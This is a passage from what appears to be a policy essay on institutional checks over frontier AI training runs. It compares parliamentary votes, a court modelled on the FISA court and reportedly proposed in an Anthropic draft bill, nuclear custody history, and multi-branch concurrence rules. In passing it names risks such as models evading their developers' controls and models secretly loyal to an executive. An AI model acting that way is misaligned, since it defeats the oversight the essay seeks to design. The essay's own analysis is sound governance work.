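The Bundestag can act quickly. After the attacks in Paris in November 2015, the German cabinet approved support for the campaign against Islamic State on 1 December, and the Bundestag consented on 4 December by 445 votes to 146. But the emergency rule can make consent almost symbolic. German troops began evacuating people from Kabul on 16 August 2021, and the Bundestag approved the mission on 25 August, one day before it ended.

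The Bundestag has approved well over a hundred requests to deploy troops and, as far as the record to 2025 shows, never rejected one. Governments may avoid proposing missions they expect the Bundestag to reject, but they can also discipline their supporters. In November 2001 Chancellor Gerhard Schröder combined a vote on sending troops to the war in Afghanistan with a vote of confidence in his government. He won by 336 votes to 326, and some members of his coalition who opposed the deployment voted for it to keep the government in office.

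Governments have also avoided parliamentary votes by classifying a military mission as routine. Germany's government did this in 2003, when German crews helped NATO monitor Turkish airspace during the Iraq war. The Constitutional Court ruled in 2008 that the government should have asked the Bundestag for approval. To prevent similar evasion, an AI law would need to define a training run precisely, and courts would need to settle disputes in much less than five years.

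Germany's ban on amendments would be worth copying. Legislators who can only approve or reject a run have less chance to tell a company what to build or whom to serve, though they can still bargain before the vote.

### Expertise, leaks, lobbying and delay

Few legislators could judge for themselves whether a safety case was sound. The US Congress had an Office of Technology Assessment to advise it on technical questions, but stopped funding the office in 1995. A committee with 20 specialists could question the government's testers, but it would still depend on them and the company for most of the evidence.

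More people would also learn the company's secrets and the intelligence behind a warning. Senator Arthur Vandenberg argued for a small atomic energy committee in 1945 partly because the executive would trust it more. The Constitution protects members of Congress from prosecution for what they say in congressional proceedings. In 1971 Senator Mike Gravel used this protection to read parts of the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, into a subcommittee's record. The same protection would let a member reveal that a president was trading permits for favours, while an official who disclosed this might go to prison.

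Lobbying is a more serious weakness. House members face an election every two years, and AI companies and investors have plenty of money to spend on those races. Leading the Future, a political fund opposed to strict AI regulation, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments, including money from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. A company could concentrate its spending on the few members who decided its applications. Bribery is also possible. In 2024 a jury convicted Robert Menendez, a former chairman of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, of taking bribes for favours that included helping Egypt obtain American military aid.

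Delay would do the most damage in decisions about individual runs. The Atomic Energy Act's 30-day period ran only while Congress was in session. Under that rule, a developer that applied in late July might have to wait until late September because of the August recess. Decisions about thresholds and the renewal of licensing powers can wait that long, and they are less likely to depend on how they affect one company. Congress could keep those decisions and leave urgent stop orders to officials who can act the same day, provided each order expired unless someone outside the executive confirmed it.

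## A court as the holder

If an official's emergency order should expire unless someone outside the executive confirms it, a judge is the obvious choice. Federal judges in the United States hold office for life, and Congress cannot cut their pay. Removing one takes impeachment by the House and a two-thirds vote in the Senate, which has convicted only eight judges since 1789. *Trump v. Slaughter* does not weaken these protections, because they come from the Constitution. A president chooses judges with the Senate's consent but has no power over them afterwards.

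Judges also have to give reasons. If a judge halted a training run, the company and the public would normally get a written opinion, which a higher court could check against the evidence.

A district judge works with a few law clerks, who rarely know how companies train AI models. Judges cannot open an investigation or send inspectors into a data centre. They wait for somebody to bring a case, then decide it largely on what the parties supply. If the Commerce Department and a company both kept quiet about a fact, the judge would probably never learn of it.

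### Anthropic's draft bill

In October 2026 Politico reported that Anthropic was circulating a draft bill under which only a judge could halt a frontier model. The Commerce Department would have to ask the federal district court in Washington for a suspension. According to CNA, the draft bars every other department, agency and officer from suspending a model's development, deployment or internal use. The events of February and June had given Anthropic a reason to want this.

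The government would have to show a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. Evaluators registered with Commerce would periodically examine companies and their models. A company could pay its evaluator as long as the fee did not depend on the result. An evaluator who found an imminent risk would have 72 hours to tell Commerce.

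Suppose an evaluator finishes on 1 March and alerts Commerce on 4 March, and government lawyers go to court that day. If ordinary federal court rules applied, the judge could issue a temporary restraining order within hours. It would last up to 14 days, and the judge could extend it once for another 14, so by 1 April the government would usually have to justify a longer suspension at a hearing. In June, by contrast, Commerce needed only a letter to take Anthropic's models offline.

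The draft does less to protect the public from the company. Press accounts describe a power to block a model's release or use, but that power may not extend to stopping a training run. The clause on evading control covers only the developer's controls, so it would not cover a model secretly loyal to the chief executive, which would be doing what its developer wanted. The FRONTIER Act would handle disloyal military systems better, because it also covers a model that evades its user's control. Charlie Bullock of the think tank LawAI called Anthropic's draft "pretty reasonable" but "weaker" than that bill.

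Critics object that a regulated company wrote the draft and could set a threshold it never expects to reach. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI* notes that none of the year's AI safety incidents caused catastrophic casualties or billions of dollars in damage. A month before the draft became public, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other campaign groups had urged Senate leaders to let the government, not AI companies, set binding safety standards.

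The draft also looks narrower than the policy framework Anthropic (2026) published in June. The framework covered a fourth risk, AI that automates research and so worsens the other dangers. In it, Anthropic opposed overriding state laws unless the federal regime was at least as strong as the framework's strongest measures. The draft would override state rules on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. Anthropic also objected to an ongoing injunction power for Commerce in a separate Senate bill, according to Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune (R), Cruz (R) and Klobuchar (D) were close to*, which relays a report by Punchbowl.

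Other evidence counts against the suspicion that Anthropic is acting out of self-interest. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted in June that people would accuse the company of proposing strict rules to lock in its dominance. But the framework applies only to developers that train models above 10^25 operations and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research. It would therefore burden Anthropic and its largest rivals but not start-ups. Newsquawk also reports that Anthropic pushed for mandatory public disclosure of risks. In any case, Congress could change the thresholds and still keep the judge.

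### How the surveillance court works

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court is the closest American example of judges who must consent before the executive acts on secret evidence. Congress created it in 1978 to control the surveillance of suspected spies. It authorises government rather than private activity, but an AI court would share some of its problems, including secret evidence and heavy reliance on officials.

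The chief justice of the United States chooses 11 district judges for the court. The statute, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *Designation of judges*, requires that they come from at least seven judicial circuits and that at least three live within 20 miles of Washington. They serve for up to seven years, cannot serve again and keep their ordinary posts.

To monitor someone in the United States, a federal officer submits a written application under oath, with the attorney general's approval. The application must show probable cause to believe that the target is a foreign power or its agent. At least seven days before seeking a decision, the government sends the court a draft. The court's lawyers review it and ask questions, and the government may add facts, narrow its request or withdraw it.

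The judge then considers the final version, normally after hearing only from the government, because telling the target would defeat the purpose. An order against an American lasts up to 90 days before the government must apply for renewal. In an emergency the attorney general can authorise surveillance immediately but must apply to the court within seven days.

A judge who refuses must explain why. The government can appeal to a review court of three judges, also chosen by the chief justice, and then to the Supreme Court. A target who does not know about the surveillance cannot appeal an approval.

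In 2015 Congress tried to make the process less one-sided by requiring the two surveillance courts to keep a list of at least five outside advisers, known as *amici curiae*. The courts must appoint one when a case raises a novel or significant question of law, unless they find that inappropriate. A 2024 law extended this to the yearly review of surveillance under Section 702, which lets agencies collect foreigners' communications from American companies without a separate order for each target. In most cases, though, nobody argues against the government. In 2024 the courts made seven appointments, while the surveillance court received 352 applications, according to the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts.

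### What the approval figures can show

The table covers applications for electronic surveillance, physical searches or both. The 2024 figures come from the Administrative Office, and the Department of Justice (2026) reproduces that office's figures for 2025.

| Outcome | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Granted as proposed | 228 (74%) | 157 (61%) |
| Modified | 64 (21%) | 82 (32%) |
| Denied in part | 15 (5%) | 15 (6%) |
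| Denied in full | 0 | 3 (1%) |
| Total decided | 307 | 257 |

The Justice Department's count makes the court look far more compliant because it includes only final applications. In 2025 the court approved all 250 that sought electronic surveillance, with changes to eight. The Administrative Office also counts proposals the government dropped after learning that the judge would not grant them, and changes judges required before the final version.

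Between 1979 and 2012 the court rejected 11 of about 33,900 final applications, and critics have long taken this low denial rate as a sign of deference. In 2013 its presiding judge, Reggie Walton, answered that the court's questions had led to substantive changes in 24 per cent of the matters it handled over three months. Newer figures support him. In 2025 judges changed or refused, at least in part, 39 per cent of what the government proposed, not counting cases in which officials added missing facts themselves.

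The judges therefore do more than sign forms. But they can question only what an application contains, so a high rate of modification does not show that the facts they relied on were true. Unchanged approvals fell from 74 to 61 per cent, which could be because judges became stricter or because applications became worse.

### Errors the judges did not see

In December 2019 Michael Horowitz, the Justice Department's inspector general, reported on four successive applications to monitor Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's campaign. He found 17 significant errors or omissions. For example, the FBI had not told the court that Page had previously given another American agency information about his contacts with Russian intelligence officers. A different judge had approved each application. The department later conceded that the last two had lacked probable cause. Horowitz found no documents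 or testimony showing that political bias had led the FBI to seek the surveillance.

He then checked whether the problem extended to other applications. Since 2001 the FBI has required agents to keep a file with a supporting document for every fact in an application. Horowitz (2020), in *Management Advisory Memorandum for the Director of the Federal Bureau of Investigation*, described a sample of 29 applications concerning Americans, chosen from more than 700 that eight field offices had submitted over five years. The FBI could not produce the file for four of them. The other 25 all contained apparent errors or poorly supported facts, about 20 each on average and about 65 in the worst case.

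Auditors from the DOJ Office of the Inspector General chose the 29 applications by judgement, not at random, and had not yet decided whether the errors mattered. According to their full audit, the department later told the court about 209 errors in those applications and considered four of them material. Most were probably minor, although the department was judging its own errors.

The FBI and the department already had a system for checking accuracy. Its reviews at the same eight offices had found about 390 problems in 39 of 42 applications, but FBI headquarters never analysed the results together. Field offices also knew in advance which applications the reviewers would examine, so they had time to find missing documents.

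An audit of supporting documents can also miss the most damaging kind of error, the omission of relevant facts. *The Scope of DOJ IG's FISA Review*, a blog post by the commentator emptywheel, points out that Horowitz had found only eight file errors in the first Page application, well below the average in the wider sample. The more serious faults were facts the FBI had left out. A developer could mislead a judge about a training run in the same way, by submitting a safety case that is accurate in every sentence but leaves out a failed test.

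### Changes since the audits

The 2024 law tried to fix some of these faults. The surveillance court must now assign lawyers to write an independent analysis of each application that targets an American, covering the application's weaknesses and whether the judge should approve it. Renewals generally go back to the judge who granted the original order, who is more likely to notice changes in the government's account. A bill in the U.S. House of Representatives (2023) had proposed similar measures. The law also requires annual reports to list each time the surveillance courts use their power to punish contempt, and the Administrative Office added this information to its 2024 report in June 2025.

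Congress then let part of the system, Section 702, expire on 12 June 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026). The court keeps its older power to approve surveillance of individual targets. Collection under Section 702 has also continued, because in March the court approved a certification that lasts a year. The Brennan Center, an advocacy group, estimates that collection can go on until 17 March 2027, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). Congress was still arguing about renewal in November.

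An AI law would also need a rule on whether a judge's order stays in force if the law expires before the order does.

### Designing a court for training runs

When Commerce asks a judge to halt a run, the company will oppose the request. A hearing risks being one-sided when the company and the government want the same result, for instance because a president wants a loyal company's run approved. A public advocate with a security clearance, access to the company's records and the right to appeal could oppose the application in such cases. The surveillance court's advisers cannot appeal, and the court appoints them in only a few cases each year.

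The judge would also need technical advisers whom neither side pays. One model is the Microsoft antitrust case, in which a committee of three software experts with access to the company's source code helped to monitor compliance, from 2002, with a settlement approved by a federal judge. The government chose one member, Microsoft chose another, and those two chose the third. It would be harder to find experts on frontier AI who have never worked for one of the developers and don't hope to.

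Published opinions would let outsiders see whether the judge treated comparable companies alike. A 2015 law requires the government to consider releasing the surveillance court's significant opinions, but the executive still controls what remains secret. In 2026 the Senate Intelligence Committee's leaders committed to getting an opinion on Section 702 violations declassified within 15 days. The administration missed that deadline, according to the campaign group Demand Progress. An AI law could avoid this problem by letting the judge publish an unclassified summary when officials miss a deadline.

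Random assignment would make it harder to choose a sympathetic judge. One person selects every member of the surveillance court, and in 2013 Republican presidents had appointed 10 of its 11 judges to the bench. The Washington district court named in Anthropic's draft generally assigns new cases to its judges at random. A later request about the same model should go to the judge who handled the first, as surveillance renewals now do.

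Misleading the court must also carry a penalty. Kevin Clinesmith, an FBI lawyer, altered an email about Page's relationship with the other agency while the FBI was preparing the last application. He pleaded guilty in 2020 and received 12 months' probation. A developer could gain billions of dollars from an approval, so its penalty would have to include losing that approval, and an executive who signed a false safety case should face prosecution. Officials who mislead the judge are harder to punish, because the Justice Department normally decides whether to prosecute them.

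### Authorising every run or reviewing a refusal

| Court's task | Who goes to court | What happens meanwhile | Decision no judge sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authorise every run | The company | The run waits | None, unless the law exempts some runs |
| Review a refusal | The refused company | The run waits | An approval |
| Order a halt | The government | The run continues unless the judge issues a temporary order | A decision not to seek a halt |

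Prior authorisation gives the strongest protection against wrongful approval, because even a company the president favours must persuade a judge. The workload would be manageable, since the surveillance court's 11 part-time judges already decide far more applications each year than there are likely to be large training runs. Anthropic's draft takes the third approach, which a president could not use to halt a rival company without a judge's agreement. He could still protect a loyal company by telling Commerce not to go to court.

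The US Constitution makes it difficult for federal courts to give prior authorisation, because it limits them to "cases" and "controversies", actual disputes about legal rights. In the 1920s Congress let a court in Washington hear appeals from the Federal Radio Commission's licensing decisions and make whatever decision it considered just. General Electric won longer broadcasting hours for its Schenectady station on such an appeal. In 1930 the Supreme Court refused to review that decision, holding that the lower court had acted as part of the licensing system and had not decided a judicial case. Congress then restricted the lower court to reviewing legal errors and whether evidence supported the commission's findings, and the Supreme Court accepted that arrangement in 1933.

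A federal judge therefore probably could not decide whether a training run was in the public interest. Judges may approve search warrants and surveillance orders after hearing only one side, but they do so by applying a fixed legal test to sworn facts, often with a criminal trial in prospect. A better precedent for an AI law may be a 1926 ruling that judges could decide citizenship applications even when the government raised no objection, because it always had the right to object. Congress could similarly make the government a party to every training application and give the judge a precise test to apply, though the present Supreme Court might not accept this.

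Reviewing refusals is constitutionally much safer, because a company that wants to train a model and a government that forbids it have an obvious dispute. To let judges review wrongful approvals too, Congress could allow rival developers to challenge them. American courts require a challenger to show concrete harm before they hear a case, which a rival can often do but a member of the public who fears a power grab usually cannot.

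### When the executive ignores a ruling

Courts depend on other people to carry out their orders. In 1952 President Harry Truman seized most US steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War. When the Supreme Court ruled against him, he returned the mills the same day.

More recent officials have been less cooperative. On 15 March 2025 Judge James Boasberg ordered the government to turn around planes carrying Venezuelan migrants out of the country, but the planes went on to El Salvador. The government argued that his spoken instruction was not binding and that his written order did not cover people who had already left the United States. In April he found probable cause to hold officials in criminal contempt. An appeals panel overturned that finding in August, and the dispute continued.

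A judge can fine or jail people who disobey an order, but the US marshals who enforce it work for the Justice Department. A president can also pardon criminal contempt, as Trump did for the Arizona sheriff Joe Arpaio in 2017. Pardons do not cover civil contempt, in which a judge imposes penalties until the person complies.

A judge could most easily enforce an order against a private company. The owner of a rented data centre would risk fines if it kept the machines running, and a bank could have to hand over the company's money. If the run belonged to the government, the judge could still forbid contractors to take part, but officials might carry on if the government owned the machines.

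Enforcing a ruling in a company's favour would depend on the form of the key. If the key existed only in law, the company could start training as soon as the judge cancelled the refusal, and officials would have to take some visible step to stop it. If chips needed a digital certificate from the regulator, officials could defeat the ruling by doing nothing. To prevent this, the lock could be designed to accept a court officer's signature in place of the regulator's, but an attacker who stole that signature could then unlock the chips. The company might still hesitate to act on the ruling, because a president who ignored a judge could threaten it with other measures.

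A leader attempting a self-coup has already decided to break the law, so a judge's order is unlikely to change his mind. But the order could still persuade engineers, data-centre staff and soldiers to refuse his instructions, if AI systems had not yet replaced them.

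## What civilian custody of nuclear weapons shows

A judge or a commission can hold a veto over machines it doesn't possess, but it must then rely on other people to obey. Physical possession looks safer. Starting in 1947, the United States tried this with nuclear weapons. A civilian agency kept the bombs, and the armed forces had to ask for them. The arrangement lasted 20 years but weakened for most of that time.

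### The commission that kept the bombs

In late 1945 Congress considered a bill that would have let serving officers help run the country's atomic programme. It instead passed the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which gave the development, manufacture and custody of nuclear weapons to the Atomic Energy Commission, a body of five full-time civilians. According to the Department of Defense's once top-secret internal account, *History of the Custody and Deployment of Nuclear Weapons* (1978), supporters thought that scientists would cooperate more readily with civilians, that civilian control would look better abroad, and that so powerful a force belonged with civilians who answered directly to the president. Civilian custody was therefore designed to restrain generals rather than the president.

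The Act made commissioners hard to dismiss, but it did not make them an independent check on the president. He could direct them to deliver weapons to the armed forces "for such use as he deems necessary in the interest of national defense", and they had no right to refuse.

The armed forces wanted custody of the weapons from the start. They argued that troops could not rely on bombs they had never handled, and that one chain of command should run from the president to the units that would fight. Norris Bradbury, director of the Los Alamos laboratory, replied that the weapons were too complicated for the military to maintain.

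The dispute became urgent in June 1948, when the Soviet Union blockaded Berlin. President Harry Truman sent bombers to Britain and West Germany but kept the nuclear weapons in the United States. In July, Defence Secretary James Forrestal asked Truman to transfer the stockpile to the military. Truman refused and said publicly that custody belonged with the civil authorities. Civilian custody survived this serious crisis only because Truman supported it.

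### How custody passed to the military

By 1950 the Atomic Energy Commission already depended on the military to look after nuclear weapons, even though it was supposed to keep them out of military hands, because it had too few staff to do the work itself. At one storage site it had 11 employees alongside about 500 military personnel, who guarded, inspected and maintained the weapons under its supervision.

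After the Korean War began in 1950, Truman let the military store bombs overseas without their nuclear cores, which the Atomic Energy Commission kept in the United States. In April 1951 he ordered the Commission to hand over a small number of cores for storage on Guam. Gordon Dean, the Commission's chairman, learned of the military's request and telephoned the White House, but Truman had already decided to approve it. At least one commissioner thought civilian custody had become "an empty concept".

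President Dwight Eisenhower released more cores in 1953. In 1955 he gave the military custody of all the weapons sent to its bases except those above 600 kilotons (about 40 times the Hiroshima bomb), which stayed with the Commission. Civilian custodians had to live on air bases and sail with the fleet. The Department of Defense said this slowed the preparation of aircraft, and the defence secretary warned that a civilian aboard a ship could reveal that it carried nuclear weapons.

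A practice alert in June 1955 exposed serious delays in transferring weapons. In April 1956 Eisenhower approved a procedure under which the custodians would automatically hand over every finished weapon, without waiting for the president, if one of several senior commanders declared a defence emergency. Later that year the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency meant to keep the weapons out of military hands, began appointing the commanders of ships and bomber bases as its custodians.

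In February 1959 Eisenhower gave the military all the weapons at its bases and on its ships, about 82 per cent of the stockpile. The stockpile had grown from about 13 weapons in 1947 to roughly 12,300. The plan for 1966 left the Commission with only 1,800 weapons, about 6 per cent of the stockpile, and its chairman, Glenn Seaborg, proposed giving those up too. The transfer would cut 36 posts and save $293,000 a year. President Lyndon Johnson ordered it in February 1967. A civilian agency still designs, builds and dismantles the weapons, but the military holds them for most of their lives, according to the Department of Defense.

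Custody by a separate body ended under pressure to keep the weapons ready for use. Missiles had cut the time for decisions from hours to minutes, and handing over a warhead would have used up those minutes. Most of the transfers had a sensible military reason, and none needed a vote in Congress. The Commission had arguably served its purpose by the time it gave up the last weapons, because the Defense Department had a civilian head and there were other safeguards, though those safeguards also constrained subordinates.

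### What a lock or a second officer prevents

By 1960 some allied squadrons in Europe kept two aircraft ready to take off within 15 minutes, and American commanders could authorise them to carry American bombs. American officials defined custody as enough control that it would take "an act of force" to obtain a weapon without authority. For slower weapons, American custodians held back a part the weapon needed to explode. Installing that part would have taken too long with some missiles, so for those they relied on an American officer's control of the launch.

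Members of the congressional atomic committee doubted that this was enough, and some went to Europe to check. Harold Agnew, a physicist who travelled with them, later described allied aircraft loaded with American bombs and guarded by one American soldier with a rifle.

A permissive action link is a lock that prevents a nuclear weapon from exploding until someone enters the correct code. President John F. Kennedy ordered the locks for weapons in Europe in 1962. A 1965 directive required them on weapons there for both American and allied forces, starting with the weapons on highest alert. A locked bomb could stay on an aircraft but be useless to a thief or to a pilot acting without orders.

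The two-person rule guards against a different danger, an insider acting alone. Nobody may be alone with a nuclear weapon or its launch controls, and each of the two people present must know enough to notice if the other does something wrong. In a Minuteman missile control centre, two officers must turn their keys together, and the switches are too far apart for one person to reach both. A second crew at another site must normally do the same, so even two conspirators in one control centre would usually fail.

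These safeguards can be weaker in practice than on paper. In written testimony for a 2017 Senate Foreign Relations Committee hearing, published in *Authority to Order the Use of Nuclear Weapons* (2019), Duke University political scientist Peter Feaver describes a "paradox of control": the more tightly senior officials restrict their subordinates, the more reason the subordinates have to find ways round the restrictions. Bruce Blair, a former missile officer, claimed that the Air Force had once set the unlocking code for its Minuteman missiles to eight zeros so that nothing would delay a launch. The Air Force denies this. Until the 1990s, the Navy's missile submarines could launch without a code from outside, because the Navy feared that an attack might cut them off from whoever held the codes.

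Even when everyone follows the rules, a lock checks only whether someone has the right code. A crew can confirm that an order came from the president, but that check does not cover the president's reasons for giving it.

### Where someone could refuse a president's order

Only the president can order the use of American nuclear weapons. The steps below would apply to a first strike as well as to retaliation.

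| Step | What happens | Room to refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Warning or proposal | Officers report an attack, or the president or an adviser proposes a strike | No order exists yet, but officers can say the evidence is weak |
| Consultation | The president normally speaks to the defence secretary and senior commanders | They can object, but the president does not need their consent |
| Authentication | The president proves his identity with a code | The duty officer can reject an impostor, but has no veto over the president |
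| Transmission | A command centre sends the launch message and unlocking codes | An officer must refuse an order that is clearly illegal |
| Launch | Crews check the message and turn their keys | The same duty applies, but crews have little information with which to judge |

General Robert Kehler, who commanded American nuclear forces from 2011 to 2013, told senators that officers do not follow orders blindly. A strike has to meet the ordinary laws of war, which require it to serve a military purpose, distinguish soldiers from civilians, and avoid civilian harm out of proportion to the military gain. Kehler said that he and other senior leaders were responsible for applying these rules to a nuclear order, and that he could refuse an illegal one (PBS, *Ex-general says nuclear launch order can be refused*, 2017).

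The duty to refuse an illegal order is a narrower safeguard than it sounds. American military law presumes that orders are lawful, so an officer who refuses one risks a court martial. Lawyers also review the standard strike options in advance, which makes it harder to call one clearly illegal when the order comes. When a senator asked what would happen after he objected, Kehler said he did not know exactly. Brian McKeon, a former Pentagon official, pointed out that a president could replace a reluctant commander. Richard Nixon had the Watergate prosecutor fired in a similar way, by turning to another official after two had refused.

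Launch crews have the least room to object. In 1973 Major Harold Hering, who was training to launch Minuteman missiles, asked how he could know that a launch order came from a sane president. The Air Force removed him from training and later discharged him.

### Whether Congress should have to consent first

The Senate hearing on nuclear launch authority on 14 November 2017 was the first by a congressional committee on the subject since 1976, according to the Arms Control Association's *Senate Examines Launch Authority*. President Trump had threatened North Korea with "fire and fury" that August. Senator Chris Murphy feared that Trump was so volatile that he might order a strike badly out of step with American interests, according to the Lincoln Daily News' *Senate committee questions Trump's nuclear authority* (2017). Bob Corker, the committee's chairman, said the hearing was not about any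 one person.

The argument for sole authority starts with the roughly 30 minutes a missile would take to arrive from Russia. A president who had to assemble Congress might lose the weapons before he could use them, and an enemy who expected such a delay would have more reason to attack first. Kehler added that confusing signals could paralyse the forces in a crisis or weaken allies' confidence in American protection. Feaver called the problem the "always/never dilemma": the weapons must always work when the president properly orders their use, and must never go off otherwise. Measures that help meet one requirement can make the other harder to meet. All three witnesses advised caution about changing the system.

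Senator Ben Cardin answered that the system still assumed a massive Soviet attack. He thought an escalating conflict with a smaller nuclear power, such as North Korea, was more likely and would probably leave a president time to consult Congress. The case for speed is strong when missiles are already on their way, but much weaker when a president is considering whether to start a nuclear war. However, a public limit on first use might worry allies who count on American nuclear weapons to deter a conventional invasion.

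The *Restricting First Use of Nuclear Weapons Act of 2025*, a U.S. Senate bill from Edward Markey and six colleagues, would separate first use from retaliation. It would forbid spending federal money on a first strike unless Congress had declared war and expressly authorised the strike. A strike would count as first use unless the defence secretary and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior military officer, had first confirmed to the president a nuclear attack on the United States or certain allies.

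It is unclear whether enemy missiles still in flight would count under the bill as an attack that had happened. A president could also dismiss a secretary who would not confirm an attack, and no court could act within minutes to stop a launch. In practice, the bill would mainly make an unauthorised first strike clearly illegal, so a commander would no longer have to base a refusal on a disputed judgement about proportionality.

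Congress has shown little interest in the restriction. Markey and Representative Ted Lieu, who also sponsors the AI Kill Switch Act, had reintroduced an earlier version of the bill in 2023, according to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Bill would prevent any American president from launching a nuclear first strike* (2023). By June 2026, CongressDocket showed no action on the Senate bill since it was referred to committee on the day Markey introduced it, and none on the House version since January 2025. In 2025 Markey also drafted a Senate amendment to add the restriction to the annual defence bill. Both bills will lapse when this Congress ends unless it passes them first.

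### Compute and uranium

The physical ingredients of a bomb may be a closer comparison for AI training than the finished weapon is. In an appendix to their paper on compute, Sastry and colleagues compare the two production processes. Miners extract uranium ore, and enrichment plants turn processed ore into reactor fuel or, if they enrich it further, material for weapons. Factories turn raw materials into chips, and data centres use the chips to train less or more capable models. In this comparison, a chip is like a centrifuge, which enriches uranium, and a data centre is like an enrichment plant. Both processes are slow, expensive and possible to monitor.

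Sastry and colleagues find the nuclear record somewhat encouraging. Governments and international inspectors keep accounts of uranium, check plants and control exports, and no terrorist has ever used a nuclear weapon. Chips may be easier to control in one respect, because a single company dominates some steps in their production. By contrast, each type of civilian equipment that the main nuclear export group controls for its possible use in weapons has between 6 and 59 manufacturers.

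The comparison between nuclear weapons and frontier AI fails in several ways. Enriched uranium has a fairly narrow range of uses, whereas a capable model has many. Chips emit no radiation for port detectors to find. The most important difference is that someone who obtains a model's weights can skip the expensive training, whereas someone who obtains a bomb's design still needs the uranium. Nuclear controls also developed through decades of crises and did not stop North Korea from building weapons.

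Governments use uranium accounting to find out whether somebody else is making a bomb. It has never limited how many bombs the president of a nuclear-armed country may order, or what he does with them. The comparison therefore supports using a key against companies, smugglers and foreign states, but provides almost no evidence that a key would restrain a head of government who has taken control of the keyholder.

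### What carries over to an AI key

The closest nuclear parallel to a veto over AI training is the Atomic Energy Commission's custody of the bombs, though some of the differences make a veto easier to apply to AI. Delaying a training run by two days would not destroy a democracy. Because a run takes weeks or months, a law could require consent from several people who do not answer to one another, which would be impossible within a missile's flight time. Officials would still complain that delay was letting a foreign rival catch up. Similar arguments about readiness arose during the Berlin blockade and the Korean War, and the president eventually accepted them.

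Other differences make an AI key easier to abuse. The power to refuse a training run gives an official leverage over a private business, while the power to withhold a launch code does not, because the government owns its nuclear weapons. A nuclear launch is also an extraordinary act that officers spend years preparing for and might refuse to carry out, whereas approving a training run for a favoured company would look like routine paperwork.

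The danger from a nuclear weapon lies in its use, so custody can matter for as long as the weapon exists. Custody of a trained AI model is much less secure because a thief can copy the model's weights and leave the original in place, whereas a stolen warhead would be missing from the inventory.

The time advantage would also disappear if the key controlled AI systems already in use by the armed forces. Commanders would object that an enemy might attack while drones waited for a civilian's signature, much as they once objected to the Commission's custodians. Some would ask for automatic release in an emergency, and they might get it after a few exercises.

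The Atomic Energy Commission's history suggests two precautions. A law that gives an independent body the key should bar the president from ordering the key's transfer, even in an emergency, without a new act of Congress. The body also needs its own staff and communications. The Commission's custodians relied heavily on military networks for their instructions, and an AI keyholder that relied on a company or the Pentagon to operate its locks could have custody in name only.

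A coded lock on AI chips could stop a thief, an engineer acting alone or a company without a permit, just as the locks on nuclear weapons stop subordinates and outsiders. But it would not protect against the person entitled to order it opened. If a president can lawfully tell the keyholder to enter the code, stronger encryption only makes it harder for everyone else to interfere.

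## Requiring several branches to agree

Concurrence is a rule under which a decision takes effect only when several separate holders agree to it. Such a rule would prevent a president from allowing AI training on his own, provided some of the holders were outside his command. For a veto over training runs, the obvious holders are an executive agency, a court and the legislature. The rule can work even if each of them sometimes fails, as long as they seldom fail at the same time.

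### Agreement to approve and agreement to refuse

A law stating only that "the branches must agree" is ambiguous, because they might have to agree either to permit a run or to stop one. If the law requires unanimous approval, any branch can block a run by withholding consent, but if it requires unanimous refusal, a run can start as long as one branch consents.

Suppose a president controls the agency and wants a loyal company to train a model while its three rivals wait. Under unanimous approval, he needs the court and the legislature to get the loyal company's run through, but the agency can refuse all three rivals and nobody can overrule it. Under unanimous refusal, he needs the court and the legislature to stop a rival, but the agency can approve the loyal company's run alone, even if the other two object.

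People who mainly fear a corporate power grab will prefer unanimous approval, because a company would have to deceive or win over every holder. But unanimity also lets a captured executive selectively refuse runs on its own. If two of the three holders must consent, the president needs one ally to either approve or block a run.

### An illustration with three holders

The probabilities below are invented to show how the rules work, and nobody has measured the real ones. Each holder has an independent 0.2 chance of being captured, and a captured holder approves a dangerous run. Separately, each holder has a 0.1 chance of wrongly refusing a harmless run.

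| Consents needed | Dangerous run approved | Harmless run blocked |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 0.008 | 0.271 |
| Two of three | 0.104 | 0.028 |
| Any one | 0.488 | 0.001 |

Unanimous approval fails only if all three holders are captured, which has a probability of 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.008. The two-of-three rule also fails if exactly two are captured. That can happen in three ways, each with a probability of 0.032, so the rule's total probability of failure is 0.104. A harmless run gets unanimous approval only if all three holders judge it correctly, which has a probability of 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.729, so the probability that it is blocked is 0.271. If companies applied for ten harmless runs a year, unanimous approval would block nearly three of them, and the two-of-three rule about one every three and a half years.

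The 0.008 figure assumes that the holders fail independently. If there is also a 0.1 chance that a single event causes all three to fail, the chance of wrongful approval under the unanimous rule rises to 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.008, or about 0.107. For example, one party might win the presidency and both houses after appointing most of the judges, or all three holders might rely on the same misleading test report. With five holders, the chance of wrongful approval would still be about 0.1, while the chance of blocking a harmless run would rise to 0.41. Giving the existing holders different sources of evidence and having different people appoint them would be more useful than adding holders.

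Now suppose the president has captured the executive, and each of the other two holders still has an independent 0.2 chance of doing what he wants. The next table leaves out honest mistakes and the shared event.

| Consents needed | President gets a loyal company's dangerous run approved | President blocks a rival's harmless run |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 0.04 | 1 |
| Two of three | 0.36 | 0.36 |
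| Any one | 1 | 0.04 |

Changing the number of consents required reduces one danger only by increasing the other. Honest mistakes make selective refusal even easier, because the president can exploit an error by a holder he has not captured. Under the two-of-three rule, such mistakes raise his chance of blocking a rival from 0.36 to about 0.48.

A law could avoid part of this trade-off by requiring all three branches to approve the government's own runs but only two to approve private ones. The president could then get around the stricter rule by asking a friendly company to apply in its own name. To prevent that, the stricter rule would also have to cover any run that the government commissioned or whose results only the government would receive.

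### How second consents work in practice

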